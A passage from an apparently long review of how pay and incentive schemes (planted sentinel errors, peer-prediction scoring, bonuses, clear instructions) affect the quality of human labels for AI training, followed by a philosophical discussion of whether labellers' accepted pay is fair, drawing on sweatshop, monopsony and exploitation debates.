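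A tenth of the work produces no new labels, which raises the cost to about 0.71 per useful label. At a 1% error rate, labellers correct eight genuine mistakes in every thousand useful labels, so each correction costs about 89. At a 20% error rate, each correction costs about 4.4. Sentinels make it affordable to motivate labellers to check the AI's answers, but checking a nearly perfect AI is still worthwhile only if its mistakes do a lot of damage.

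Yin and colleagues combine sentinels with a method for choosing which items to send to people, favouring those where the AI is likely to be wrong. They tested the combination on two existing datasets, a survey of American opinion after the 2020 election and a dataset on protein structure. For equally precise estimates, the combined method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins.

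The tests used simulated labellers that chose exactly the effort the formula predicts, and the alternatives had to pay them enough to get an effort of 0.8. The savings are therefore estimates that hold only if real people respond to pay as the model assumes.

### Objections to sentinels

Labellers may learn to recognise sentinels. If they could spot every one without effort, they would correct those and copy the AI's answers to the rest. Yin and colleagues reply that partial recognition weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. A labeller who thinks an ordinary-looking task has an 8% chance of being a sentinel, instead of 10%, lowers their effort from 0.8 to 0.64. The buyer can also use the AI's real past mistakes that people later corrected, which contain no telltale alterations. This seems a good answer while the supply lasts, but a very accurate AI makes few new mistakes to reuse, and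 old ones may come from a model with different weaknesses.

Artificial mistakes are easier to produce, but it is harder to avoid making them too small or too obvious. If the buyer moves a box by two pixels, a careful labeller may reasonably accept it. A labeller can spot the mistake without looking closely if the buyer moves the box across the street. Yin and colleagues think this problem matters less in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes much more effort than correcting it.

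Another objection is that planted errors deceive labellers, because the buyer presents an answer it knows to be false as the AI's. The buyer can largely meet this objection by announcing the sentinel rate and the bonus beforehand. The model requires this anyway, because labellers can't respond to an incentive they don't know about. Labellers then agree to be tested without knowing when, as with gold questions. The buyer also knows which tasks are sentinels, so it can keep uncorrected ones out of the training data. Planted errors also make an AI with a 1% error rate seem wrong about 11% of the time. The model assumes that labellers never change a correct suggestion to an incorrect one, but real labellers who distrust the AI might.

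The buyer also has to know what effort costs the labeller. If checking costs twice as much as the buyer thinks, a bonus of 8 produces an effort of 0.4. Yin and colleagues tested this by making their simulated labellers respond with only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still beat the alternatives. They emphasise that effort stayed above zero, but it averaged half of what the buyer had planned. A buyer could estimate costs from a pilot study and adjust the bonus.

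Sentinels are less useful against chatbots that labellers use on their own, because the buyer doesn't control the chatbots' suggestions. The buyer could add questions that chatbots are known to get wrong, but this makes the batch less representative, and the questions stop working when the chatbots improve.

### Removing the agreement that an AI explains

Sentinels also require correct answers, which preference tasks usually lack. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule doesn't need them. It pays labellers for agreeing with each other, minus the agreement expected from guessing. But labellers who all copy the same chatbot, or who always pick the longer answer, can earn this pay without judging the items, because they agree far more often on shared items than on unrelated ones.

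Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt this kind of rule. The buyer first gets its own answers from an AI. It then compares Ana's and Ben's answers on a shared post with their answers on unrelated posts, using only posts to which the AI gave the same answer. For example, if Ana and Ben copied the same answers, they call every post that the AI calls harmful harmful too, so they match just as often on unrelated posts as on shared ones and score zero. If they worked carefully, they will tend to agree about which of these posts the AI got wrong, and this agreement earns points.

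Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the labellers'. The buyer then has to pay $14.65 per point to make care worthwhile, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule when 80% of posts have the same answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this rises to $49.34. Rewarding care costs more as the AI improves, much as it does when the buyer pays for accuracy. A labeller who honestly agrees with the AI about everything also scores zero.

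The method works perfectly only if the buyer's AI answers account for all the agreement that copying produces. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3,459 social media comments, which Mechanical Turk workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons that people on Prolific had made between AI answers. They collected three separate sets of answers from each of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some agreement remained unaccounted for even when the labeller's and the buyer's answers came from the same model, because a chatbot doesn't answer identically every time. More remained when the two sets of answers came from different models.

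A weaker condition did hold. Once the buyer adjusted for the model that the copiers used, two people's answers were more closely related to each other than a person's answers were to the model's. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a condition is enough for careful work to score higher than copying or guessing on some or all items. It isn't enough to deter someone who judges each item and then combines that judgement with the model's, but a labeller who has already done the work has little reason to do this.

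They then replaced some of the real labellers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen original labeller would outscore a randomly chosen cheat, for which 50% would be no better than a coin flip:

| Data | Without adjusting for AI answers | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | 70% | 85% |
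| Hateful comments | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 89% | 91% |

The adjustment helped most with preferences, where buyers have the fewest alternatives. Even there, a cheat would outscore a genuine labeller about 15% of the time, so the score is better used to decide whose work to inspect than to refuse pay. Some of the original labellers may have been careless or used AI, which would make the method look worse than it is.

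A buyer who doesn't know which chatbot people use can compute a score for each likely one and take the lowest. AI answers for half the items were usually enough to beat the unadjusted rule. A more basic limitation is that the five models are far weaker than today's. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much more accurate than people, the agreement left after the adjustment may consist of mistakes that people share, which the rule would then reward.

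### An experiment on following AI advice

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether pay changes how much people rely on an AI. In their model, a person can accept the AI's suggestion without effort or work to solve the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence and solving the task takes effort worth 0.6 pence. A rational person then solves it only if their chance of being right is more than ten percentage points higher than the AI's. A bonus for people who solve the task correctly themselves can remove this bias towards the AI if it equals the value of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. For someone who is right 75% of the time, that is 0.8 pence.

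The experiment had 180 participants on Prolific, with 60 in each of three groups. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence. They could accept the suggestion or solve the task themselves, in which case the suggestion disappeared and they picked from 16 categories. Participants in all three groups could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

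| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it correctly | None | 3p | 6p |
| Suggestions accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

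Both bonuses clearly made people rely less on the AI, but the evidence that the targeted bonus improved their answers is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report highly significant differences in overall accuracy, but by their own measure the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which groups of 60 are too small to detect reliably. The 7.4-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising, though also uncertain. People with the targeted bonus found the task more mentally demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying the average number of images completed by average accuracy suggests that they gave about 15 correct answers in the five minutes, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus.

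Some people also learned to collect the bonus without thinking for themselves, by clicking to solve the task and then entering the AI's suggestion from memory. Participants with a bonus on every image chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% without a bonus. Part of the increase is honest agreement, since people who solve more tasks will match the AI more often. But one participant said they would solve a task to get the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was correct.

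## What experiments show about pay and label quality

The theory predicts that higher flat pay attracts more workers but does not make them more careful, while a large enough bonus for good answers does. Researchers have tested these predictions since 2009, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their results are easy to misread without separating three questions: whether higher pay gets more work done, whether it improves the work, and whether a bonus for quality improves the work more than paying the same amount unconditionally.

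### Higher pay and more work

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran one of the first of these experiments in 2009. The Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's magazine, describes how they shuffled traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart and paid people to put them back in order. They assigned each person to one of three pay levels without telling them. People on higher pay completed more tasks but were no more accurate.

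Mason and Watts found that, after doing the work, people tended to say it should have paid more than it did, and those who had been paid more named higher amounts. They attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. If people base their idea of fair pay on what they are offered, those on high pay feel no better treated than those on low pay.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) give a simpler explanation in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. As is usual with a fixed price per task, people earn most by doing each task just well enough and moving on to the next.

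A larger experiment, reported in *How (not) to motivate online workers*, confirms that higher pay increases output. Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues invited 2,700 people to spend ten minutes typing out fragments of an ancient Latin text for $2. Those who also got 1 cent or 5 cents for each fragment they submitted produced more. The researchers expected quality to fall, since faster typing earned more, but found no significant change.

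*In Crowd Veritas* reports that pay also affects whether workers abandon a task partway through, but not whether they return for the second round of a longer study.

### Higher pay and better work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve quality. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to find them. After accepting the job, a third of the workers learned that they would get another $1 however many mistakes they found. Another third would get the $1 only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. When the buyer could reject bad work, as is usual, both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers paid only 50 cents.

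Paying the dollar unconditionally therefore cost about 77 cents for each additional mistake found. Paying it conditionally cost about 36 cents, because fewer than half of the workers earned it.

In the theory, an unconditional dollar doesn't affect how carefully people work. Ho and colleagues think it did here because workers never regard pay on Mechanical Turk as fully unconditional. If their work is rejected, they lose the payment and their approval rating, which buyers use to screen applicants, suffers. To test this explanation, the researchers promised half of each group the basic 50 cents for finding a single mistake. Among people with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

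Ho and colleagues therefore add the worker's beliefs to the standard model. A worker chooses the quality *q* that maximises

*p* × Pr(accepted given *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus given *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus, *c*(*q*) is the effort cost and the probabilities are whatever the worker believes them to be.

In the running example, suppose the labeller thinks the buyer will accept all careful work but reject careless work 20% of the time. At flat pay of $14, careful work leaves $10 after effort, and careless work leaves 0.8 × $14 − $1 = $10.20 on average. At $20, careful work leaves $16 and careless work $15. The raise makes careful work the better choice because the labeller now loses $20 instead of $14 when work is rejected.

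Among workers who could earn the conditional bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference to quality, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the fear of rejection. This supports contracts that combine a secure base with a bonus, which seem to protect labellers from rejection without making them careless. The fear of rejection may also matter less in other settings. Fest and colleagues told some workers that approval would be automatic, and those workers' results did not differ from the others'.

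### When a bonus for quality helps

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers. Most made little difference. The two that improved accuracy both tied pay to other workers' answers, and workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating what others would say. These results are more encouraging for peer prediction than the Halloween experiment, in which few players were consistently honest. However, some of the success could be luck because the study made so many comparisons.

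Shaw and colleagues also tried ordinary bonuses for accuracy, which had no clear effect, but the bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. When Ho and colleagues varied the bonus in their proofreading task, 5 cents on top of 50 also made little or no difference. Larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. On average, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus.

The pass mark mattered less than the size of the bonus. Workers who had to find 75% of the mistakes that others found to earn the bonus did better than workers offered no bonus, and those who had to find 25% probably did too. At 100%, the improvement was not significant, perhaps because some workers gave up.

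Workers whose target was 25% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.9 more mistakes than workers told to find five, even though the 25% target never required more than five. This is consistent with the prediction that labellers ease off once they know they have passed. However, the workers told to find five read just as far into the article, so they didn't simply stop after finding five.

Ho and colleagues then tested a $1 bonus on three other tasks:

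| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per minute | Better than the same money paid unconditionally |
| Copying out handwriting | No | None overall |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No | None |

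People copying out handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so there was little to improve. Those transcribing speech were only 75.4% accurate, but seem to have been unable to do better.

Both results fit the formula for the smallest bonus that works, which implies that no affordable bonus is large enough if care hardly changes the chance of passing the check. Ho and colleagues suggest that buyers first run a small pilot at flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better. This test is sensible but not conclusive, because slower workers may also be more able or conscientious.

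### Pay changes and very small bonuses

Yin, Chen and Sun gave people two short tasks in a row, with a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for doing each one well. The tasks were either clicking a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes or finding all five differences between two pictures. For each type of task, they tested ten combinations of bonuses, with 100 people per combination.

When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues point out that even 4 cents was four times the base pay for a task, so it may already have been enough to get people's best effort. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses helped at all.

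But changing the bonus between tasks did affect people's work. Yin, Chen and Sun compared people whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 with people who had 4 cents both times. Relative to the second group, the first group's performance dropped by 36 clicks, or 0.62 differences, from the first task to the second. Both groups had the same bonus in the second task, so the theory predicts equal effort. Yin, Chen and Sun suggest that the first bonus sets people's idea of fair pay, and that they hold back effort when they get less.

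This supports Mason and Watts's idea of anchoring. People may accept whatever pay they start with as normal, yet still react when it changes. A buyer who attracts labellers with generous pay and then cuts it could therefore end up with worse labels than one who paid the lower rate throughout. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers excluded the roughly one in five participants who couldn't correctly say afterwards how the bonus had changed.

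Very small bonuses are also a problem for the theory, which predicts that they have no effect. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved scores, but students offered a very small one scored worse than those offered none. One explanation is that a token payment weakens people's pride or enjoyment in doing well, though psychologists disagree about this.

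### Clear instructions compared with a bonus

A buyer can also get better labels by explaining the task better. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) compared clearer instructions with a bonus in one experiment. They asked 307 people on Prolific to classify 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users.

Each person got one of three sets of instructions at random. The vague "standard" required only that wheelchair users be able to enter without another person's help. The clear "rules" banned steps at the entrance, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required any ramp to be safe, easy to use and have a handrail. The "incomplete rules" left out the height limit and the handrail.

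Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if eight out of ten randomly selected answers were right. The paper gives the base pay as £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes, but the instructions described it as £4.50 an hour. Participants may therefore have thought the bonus was several times their base pay.

| Group | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
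| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to clear rules |
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| Without a bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| With a bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

Clear rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points compared with the vague standard, while the bonus raised it by 1.9. The bonus also slowed people down by 27%, compared with 15% for clear rules, and slower work costs more if the buyer pays by the hour.

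At these levels of accuracy, about two-thirds of people would earn the bonus. The buyer would spend about £2 per person to get two more right answers. That is £1 for each extra right answer, compared with about 6 pence for an average right answer at the base pay of £4.50. Clear rules produced 11 more right answers per person without any extra pay. Laux and colleagues didn't measure the cost of writing the rules, but a buyer can spread it over thousands of images.

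The bonus was probably large enough to motivate effort. For someone with 75% accuracy, improving to 80% would raise the chance of earning it from 53% to 68%, which is worth about 46 pence for a few minutes' work. People did take more time, but extra time doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a ramp needs a handrail.

This comparison favours the rules, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were right. Someone given the vague standard who accepted a ramp without a handrail would be marked wrong, even if a wheelchair user could manage the ramp. Laux and colleagues reply that people given the rules still made mistakes, that the rules drew on German building codes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable.

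Their reply is convincing for a buyer who wants labellers to apply a fixed definition. It doesn't extend to preference labels meant to record people's own views, because detailed rules would replace those views with the buyer's. Even for classification, the 10.7 points measure both how much it helps labellers to know what the buyer means and how much clarity helps them judge.

*Counting on Consensus* concludes from earlier research that bonuses work better when the criteria are clear. This is expected in theory, because taking care improves accuracy less when instructions are vague, so a larger bonus is needed to encourage it.

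Laux and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that clear rules made the bonus more effective. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with clear rules, but their improvement was about two to four points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, compared with an average improvement of about two points.

### Preference labels and expert work

Few trials, even in 2025 and 2026, have tested how pay affects preference labels or expert labelling. The gold-question experiment on chatbot answers offered everyone the same bonus, so it couldn't measure the bonus's effect.

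*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It tested an accuracy bonus for raters who worked with or without an AI assistant. Without the assistant, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With either of two kinds of assistance, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus, but again not significantly. The bonus also failed to reduce over-reliance on the AI, perhaps because it paid as much for copying a correct suggestion as for checking it. Holstein and colleagues' bonus, which people earned only by solving the task themselves, did reduce reliance.

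*ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered mathematics questions, alone or with a chatbot. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher in the pilot that paid a small bonus for each correct answer. Since these were separate pilots, differences between the participants may explain some of the gap.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, published up to November 2023. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and the few that varied them reached mixed conclusions. Only five discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants.

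The older results may not hold for lawyers or doctors who write and grade chatbot answers. Laux and colleagues cite several reviews which agree that financial incentives improve performance on boring work, but disagree about interesting work. Professionals may also care more about their reputation or the next contract than about a bonus on one batch. On the other hand, extra effort does improve much expert labelling. For example, someone who spends longer checking a financial model will usually find more mistakes.

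### How wrong labels affect the trained model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong preference labels affect a model trained on them. They built a large scoring model and treated its preferences as correct. They then trained a smaller language model to summarise Reddit posts or hold a conversation, using labels that were wrong between 5% and 50% of the time. They measured success by the win rate, the share of prompts on which the scoring model preferred the trained model's answer to one from the same model before this training.

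When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training on labels that were 45% wrong still helped slightly, but training on completely random labels did harm.

In the running example, careful labellers are wrong 10% of the time and careless ones 50%. If a quarter of the labels come from careless people, 20% of all labels are wrong, and if three-quarters do, 40% are. Shifting another tenth of the labels from careful to careless people adds 4 percentage points of wrong labels in either case. On Gao, Alon and Metzler's figures, this reduces the win rate by less than 4 points when 20% of labels were already wrong, and by roughly 8 to 12 points when 40% were. Care is therefore worth more to a buyer when the rest of the data is bad, but its value was fixed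 in the simple contracts of the earlier sections.

The figures also support Liu and colleagues' argument that a buyer can't judge one labeller by the finished model. If one careful labeller out of 200 started guessing, the win rate would fall by less than 0.2 points.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a seemingly milder effect, but it used random labels, which are right half the time in a choice between two answers. Replacing a quarter of a scoring model's training labels with random ones lowered its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of questions about which answer is better, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. At that point about a quarter of the labels were wrong, a level at which Gao, Alon and Metzler also found moderate damage.

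Nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences disagreed with experts'. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are wrong in one widely used dataset, 39% in another and 48% in a third. Such estimates partly depend on counting honest disagreement as error. The 2026 paper notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, and extra care from labellers wouldn't necessarily change that.

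Human labels can be worse than guesses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined people's judgements of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, where the simulation supplies a correct answer. In two datasets, 60% and 55% of the judgements were wrong. Carelessness alone would produce an error rate of about 50%, so these people were probably judging by something other than the simulation's measure of success. Better instructions might fix that, but a bonus wouldn't help if it didn't reveal the right criterion.

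No published experiment seems to have randomly varied labellers' pay and then trained models on the resulting labels. Combining Laux and colleagues' results with Gao, Alon and Metzler's win rates gives a rough idea of how large the effects might be. Clear rules reduced wrong answers from about 25% to 14%, which would raise the win rate by less than 11 points, and the bonus would raise it by less than 2. The actual effects could be quite different, because labelling entrances is very different from judging chatbot answers, and Gao, Alon and Metzler used small models and simulated errors.

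Developers can also try to remove bad labels afterwards. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only the comparisons in which one answer was clearly better according to their scoring model. This improved the trained model when the errors were mostly in close comparisons, even though it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help with random errors, such as those of a labeller who flips a coin, which are as common in clear comparisons as in close ones. A developer could instead discard labels that contradict a confident scoring model, but that would also remove the honest answers of people with unusual views.

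## Is pay that a labeller accepts therefore fair?

When a labeller accepts a job whose pay satisfies individual rationality, it is tempting to conclude that the pay must be fair. Spelled out, the argument from acceptance is:

1. The labeller took the job knowing its terms.
2. So it leaves the labeller no worse off than the best alternative.
3. A voluntary deal that benefits both sides wrongs neither.
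4. So the pay is fair.

Philosophers have debated this reasoning mostly in the context of sweatshops, workplaces with low pay, long hours and unsafe conditions, often in poor countries. Much of that debate also applies to labelling.

### The case for the argument

In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2007) gives two reasons to respect a worker's decision to take a bad job. The decision is an exercise of the worker's autonomy, and it shows what the worker prefers. An outsider who thinks a labeller in Nairobi should refuse a few dollars a day probably knows less about the alternatives than the labeller does. In *Answering the Left-Libertarian Critique of Sweatshops*, Zwolinski adds that people in poor countries take such jobs eagerly, which suggests that these are often the best jobs available.

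Labellers' own demands suggest that the work is worth having. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. People who make these demands want the work on better terms.

The argument's strongest support is the nonworseness claim, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer formulated but did not accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) states that if A has a right not to deal with B at all, then a deal that benefits them both, that both consent to and that harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no deal.

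In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) illustrates the puzzle with two electronics firms. "Apple" uses sweatshops in China, while "Mapple" uses automated factories in California. People condemn Apple and praise Mapple, although only Apple has given any poor worker a better option. Similarly, a company that trains its model on AI-generated answers instead of hiring Kenyan labellers pays them nothing, but nobody accuses it of underpaying them.

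One response is that hiring people creates new duties towards them. Benjamin Powell and Zwolinski accept that it might, but argue that workers can waive those duties if the employer wouldn't otherwise hire them.

### What labellers earn

If acceptance makes pay fair, then a very wide range of pay is fair. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

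Kenyan labellers earn far less. Koebler, who visited Nairobi in early 2026, writes that they often make a few dollars a day. An American on the survey's median wage makes $5 in 20 minutes. A dollar buys more in Nairobi, so the difference in living standards is smaller than the difference in pay, but still large.

Experts are at the other end. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, collects the rates platforms advertise, and its companion page, *The AI Training Rate Card*, compares them by platform and type of work.

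| Labellers | Date | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | March 2026 | Often a few dollars a day | Koebler |
| United States, 160 data workers | April to July 2025 | Median $15 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| All advertised roles, any country | 5 December 2026 | Median $50 an hour, typically $35 to $150 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | 7 November to 4 December 2026 | Median $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform, $300 on the highest | AITraining.jobs |

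The first two rows show what people earn, while the last two show the rates platforms advertise. Advertised rates leave out unpaid time, and a well-paid role may offer only a few hours of work. The last row combines very different professions, so some of the twelvefold gap between platforms probably reflects differences in the work.

Few people can check a legal argument, so skill explains part of the range in pay, but not all of it. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes highly educated young people in Yaoundé, Cameroon, who label data for international platforms for very little. One student, called Boris in the article, has spent his evenings for months in an internet café where an old generator keeps the connection running during power cuts.

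Venezuela is another example. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, interviews a Yale researcher who has studied Venezuelan labellers since 2019. Posada chose the country after a colleague analysed web traffic to labelling platforms and found that a surprising amount came from there. Venezuelans had become some of the industry's most important workers while their economy was collapsing. The collapse left them with worse alternatives to labelling without making them any better at it.

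Professionals can lose their alternatives too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that the people doing expert labelling include corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

In the running example, careful work on the batch takes $4 worth of effort, so someone with a $10 outside option will accept as little as $14, someone with a $2 outside option $6, and someone with a 50-cent outside option $4.50, even though all three do the same work equally well. The real difference may be larger, because people who are short of money tend to put up with the same strain for less, which would put the value of their effort below $4.

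A defender of the argument could reply that prices vary from place to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Locke's view that a merchant may charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in one with normal supplies. Locke thought it unjust, however, to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. By this standard, Outlier does nothing wrong when it pays what is customary in each country, but it would be wrong to find out which labellers were desperate and pay them less than their neighbours.

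### What the labeller knew

Labellers often can't tell beforehand how long a task will take, how much unpaid time it will involve or how likely the buyer is to reject the result, so their acceptance shows only that they expected the task to be worth taking.

The effects of the work on their health are even harder to predict. Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, who used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job writing the messages of supposed AI companions to lonely people who wanted sexual conversation. After months of this he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and could no longer be intimate with his wife. He presumably knew what kind of material he would see, but he could hardly have predicted these effects. Non-disclosure agreements make such effects harder to foresee,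 because they discourage people who have done the work from warning those considering it.

People who stay after finding all this out do accept the job knowingly. That is a good reply when a labeller has worked for two years and could leave at any time, but it doesn't help someone who has already been harmed or hasn't been paid for finished work.

Another possible reply is that it isn't unfair for one side to know more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that universities make their living from knowing things their students don't. But students pay to learn those things, while a buyer that doesn't disclose how often it rejects work is hiding part of the price. The buyer has these figures and could easily publish them.

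Labellers may also know that a job is better than nothing without knowing that someone else pays more for the same work. The gaps in advertised rates between platforms suggest that this is common, though some labellers on low-paying platforms may have been turned down by higher-paying ones.

Better disclosure could fix most of these problems. A buyer that published typical completion times, rejection rates and health risks could reasonably say that its labellers knew the terms, but the rest of the argument that accepted pay is fair would still need defending.

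### Who sets the best alternative

A labeller's best alternative is often another labelling job, so how good an offer looks depends on what other buyers pay. Suppose two buyers each value a careful batch at $20, and a labeller has no better option than to work for one of them. If both pay $14, the labeller nets $10 with either, so either offer is acceptable. If both pay $20, the labeller nets $16 with either and would no longer accept $14. Individual rationality holds in both cases, and the labeller accepts $14 in the first partly because the other buyer also pays $14.

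Monopsony originally meant a market with a single buyer, but economists now use the word for an employer's power to hold down wages without losing all its workers. They measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which an employer's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. A lower elasticity means the employer has more power. Under perfect competition the elasticity is infinite, because even a tiny pay cut would drive every worker to a competitor.

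In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated the elasticity of labour supply to an individual buyer on Amazon Mechanical Turk in two ways. They used machine learning on a large set of advertised tasks to isolate differences in pay unrelated to the nature of the task, and they reanalysed five experiments that had randomly varied pay. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so a buyer that cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its workers.

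This is surprising for a website where workers can choose between many buyers and switch with a click. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) lists three sources of monopsony power: the difficulty of finding another job, differences in what workers want from a job, and a small number of employers. The first two seem more likely on Mechanical Turk. Some workers get up at 3 a.m. to catch a good task, so finding other well-paid work there isn't easy for them.

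The *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) contains a model that connects this to individual rationality. Each worker who sees a job has a reservation value, the lowest pay at which they would accept it. When a buyer cuts pay, it loses only the workers whose reservation values are above the new rate. In the simplest version, the number who accept pay *w* is proportional to *w*^ε, where ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is the elasticity. If a finished task is worth *v* to the buyer, its profit is proportional to

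(*v* − *w*) × *w*^ε,

which is largest when *w* = *v* × ε/(1 + ε). With an elasticity of 0.1, the most profitable pay is one-eleventh of what the task is worth. A buyer that values a task at 55 cents would therefore pay 5 cents.

This is consistent with the claim that labellers are no worse off than with their best alternative, and in one respect supports it. Under the same formula, a buyer that halved its pay would lose only about 7% of its workers, so most of them must earn well above the least they would accept. But the buyer gets most of the gain. In the 55-cent example, it gains 50 cents on each task, while the average worker gains about 4.5 cents.

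These figures assume that the elasticity stays at 0.1 however low the pay goes, which is unlikely. Some workers may also accept low pay because they haven't noticed better tasks, rather than because they value the work so highly. The estimate also doesn't show that buyers use all their power, and Caldwell and colleagues warn that the gap between pay and what workers produce is a poor guide to elasticity. The data come from Mechanical Turk in its earlier years. Vendors competing for a small number of specialist doctors probably have much less power over them.

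### Taking unfair advantage

A well-known objection is that a voluntary deal can benefit both sides and still wrong one of them. Suppose someone finds a hiker lost in the desert and charges $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both gain, since the hiker would rather lose $1,000 than die. Most people still think the seller exploits the hiker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as taking unfair advantage of them. The hiker is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one, and the argument from acceptance rests only on the first comparison.

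The second comparison requires some idea of what a fair deal would be, and philosophers disagree about this. An obvious suggestion is to split the gains equally. Suppose that a careful batch is worth $20 to the buyer:

| Outside option | Lowest pay the labeller accepts | Total gain to share | Pay if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $14 | $6 | $17 |
| $2 | $6 | $14 | $13 |
| $0.50 | $4.50 | $15.50 | $12.25 |

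A buyer that pays the lowest acceptable amount keeps the whole gain, and it gains most from the labellers with the worst alternatives. An equal split would give all three labellers more, but it would still pay the poorest the least for identical work because it takes their outside options as given. Requiring an equal split also gives the wrong answer for the hiker. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, nearly all the gain goes to the hiker, so by that standard the hiker is exploiting the seller.

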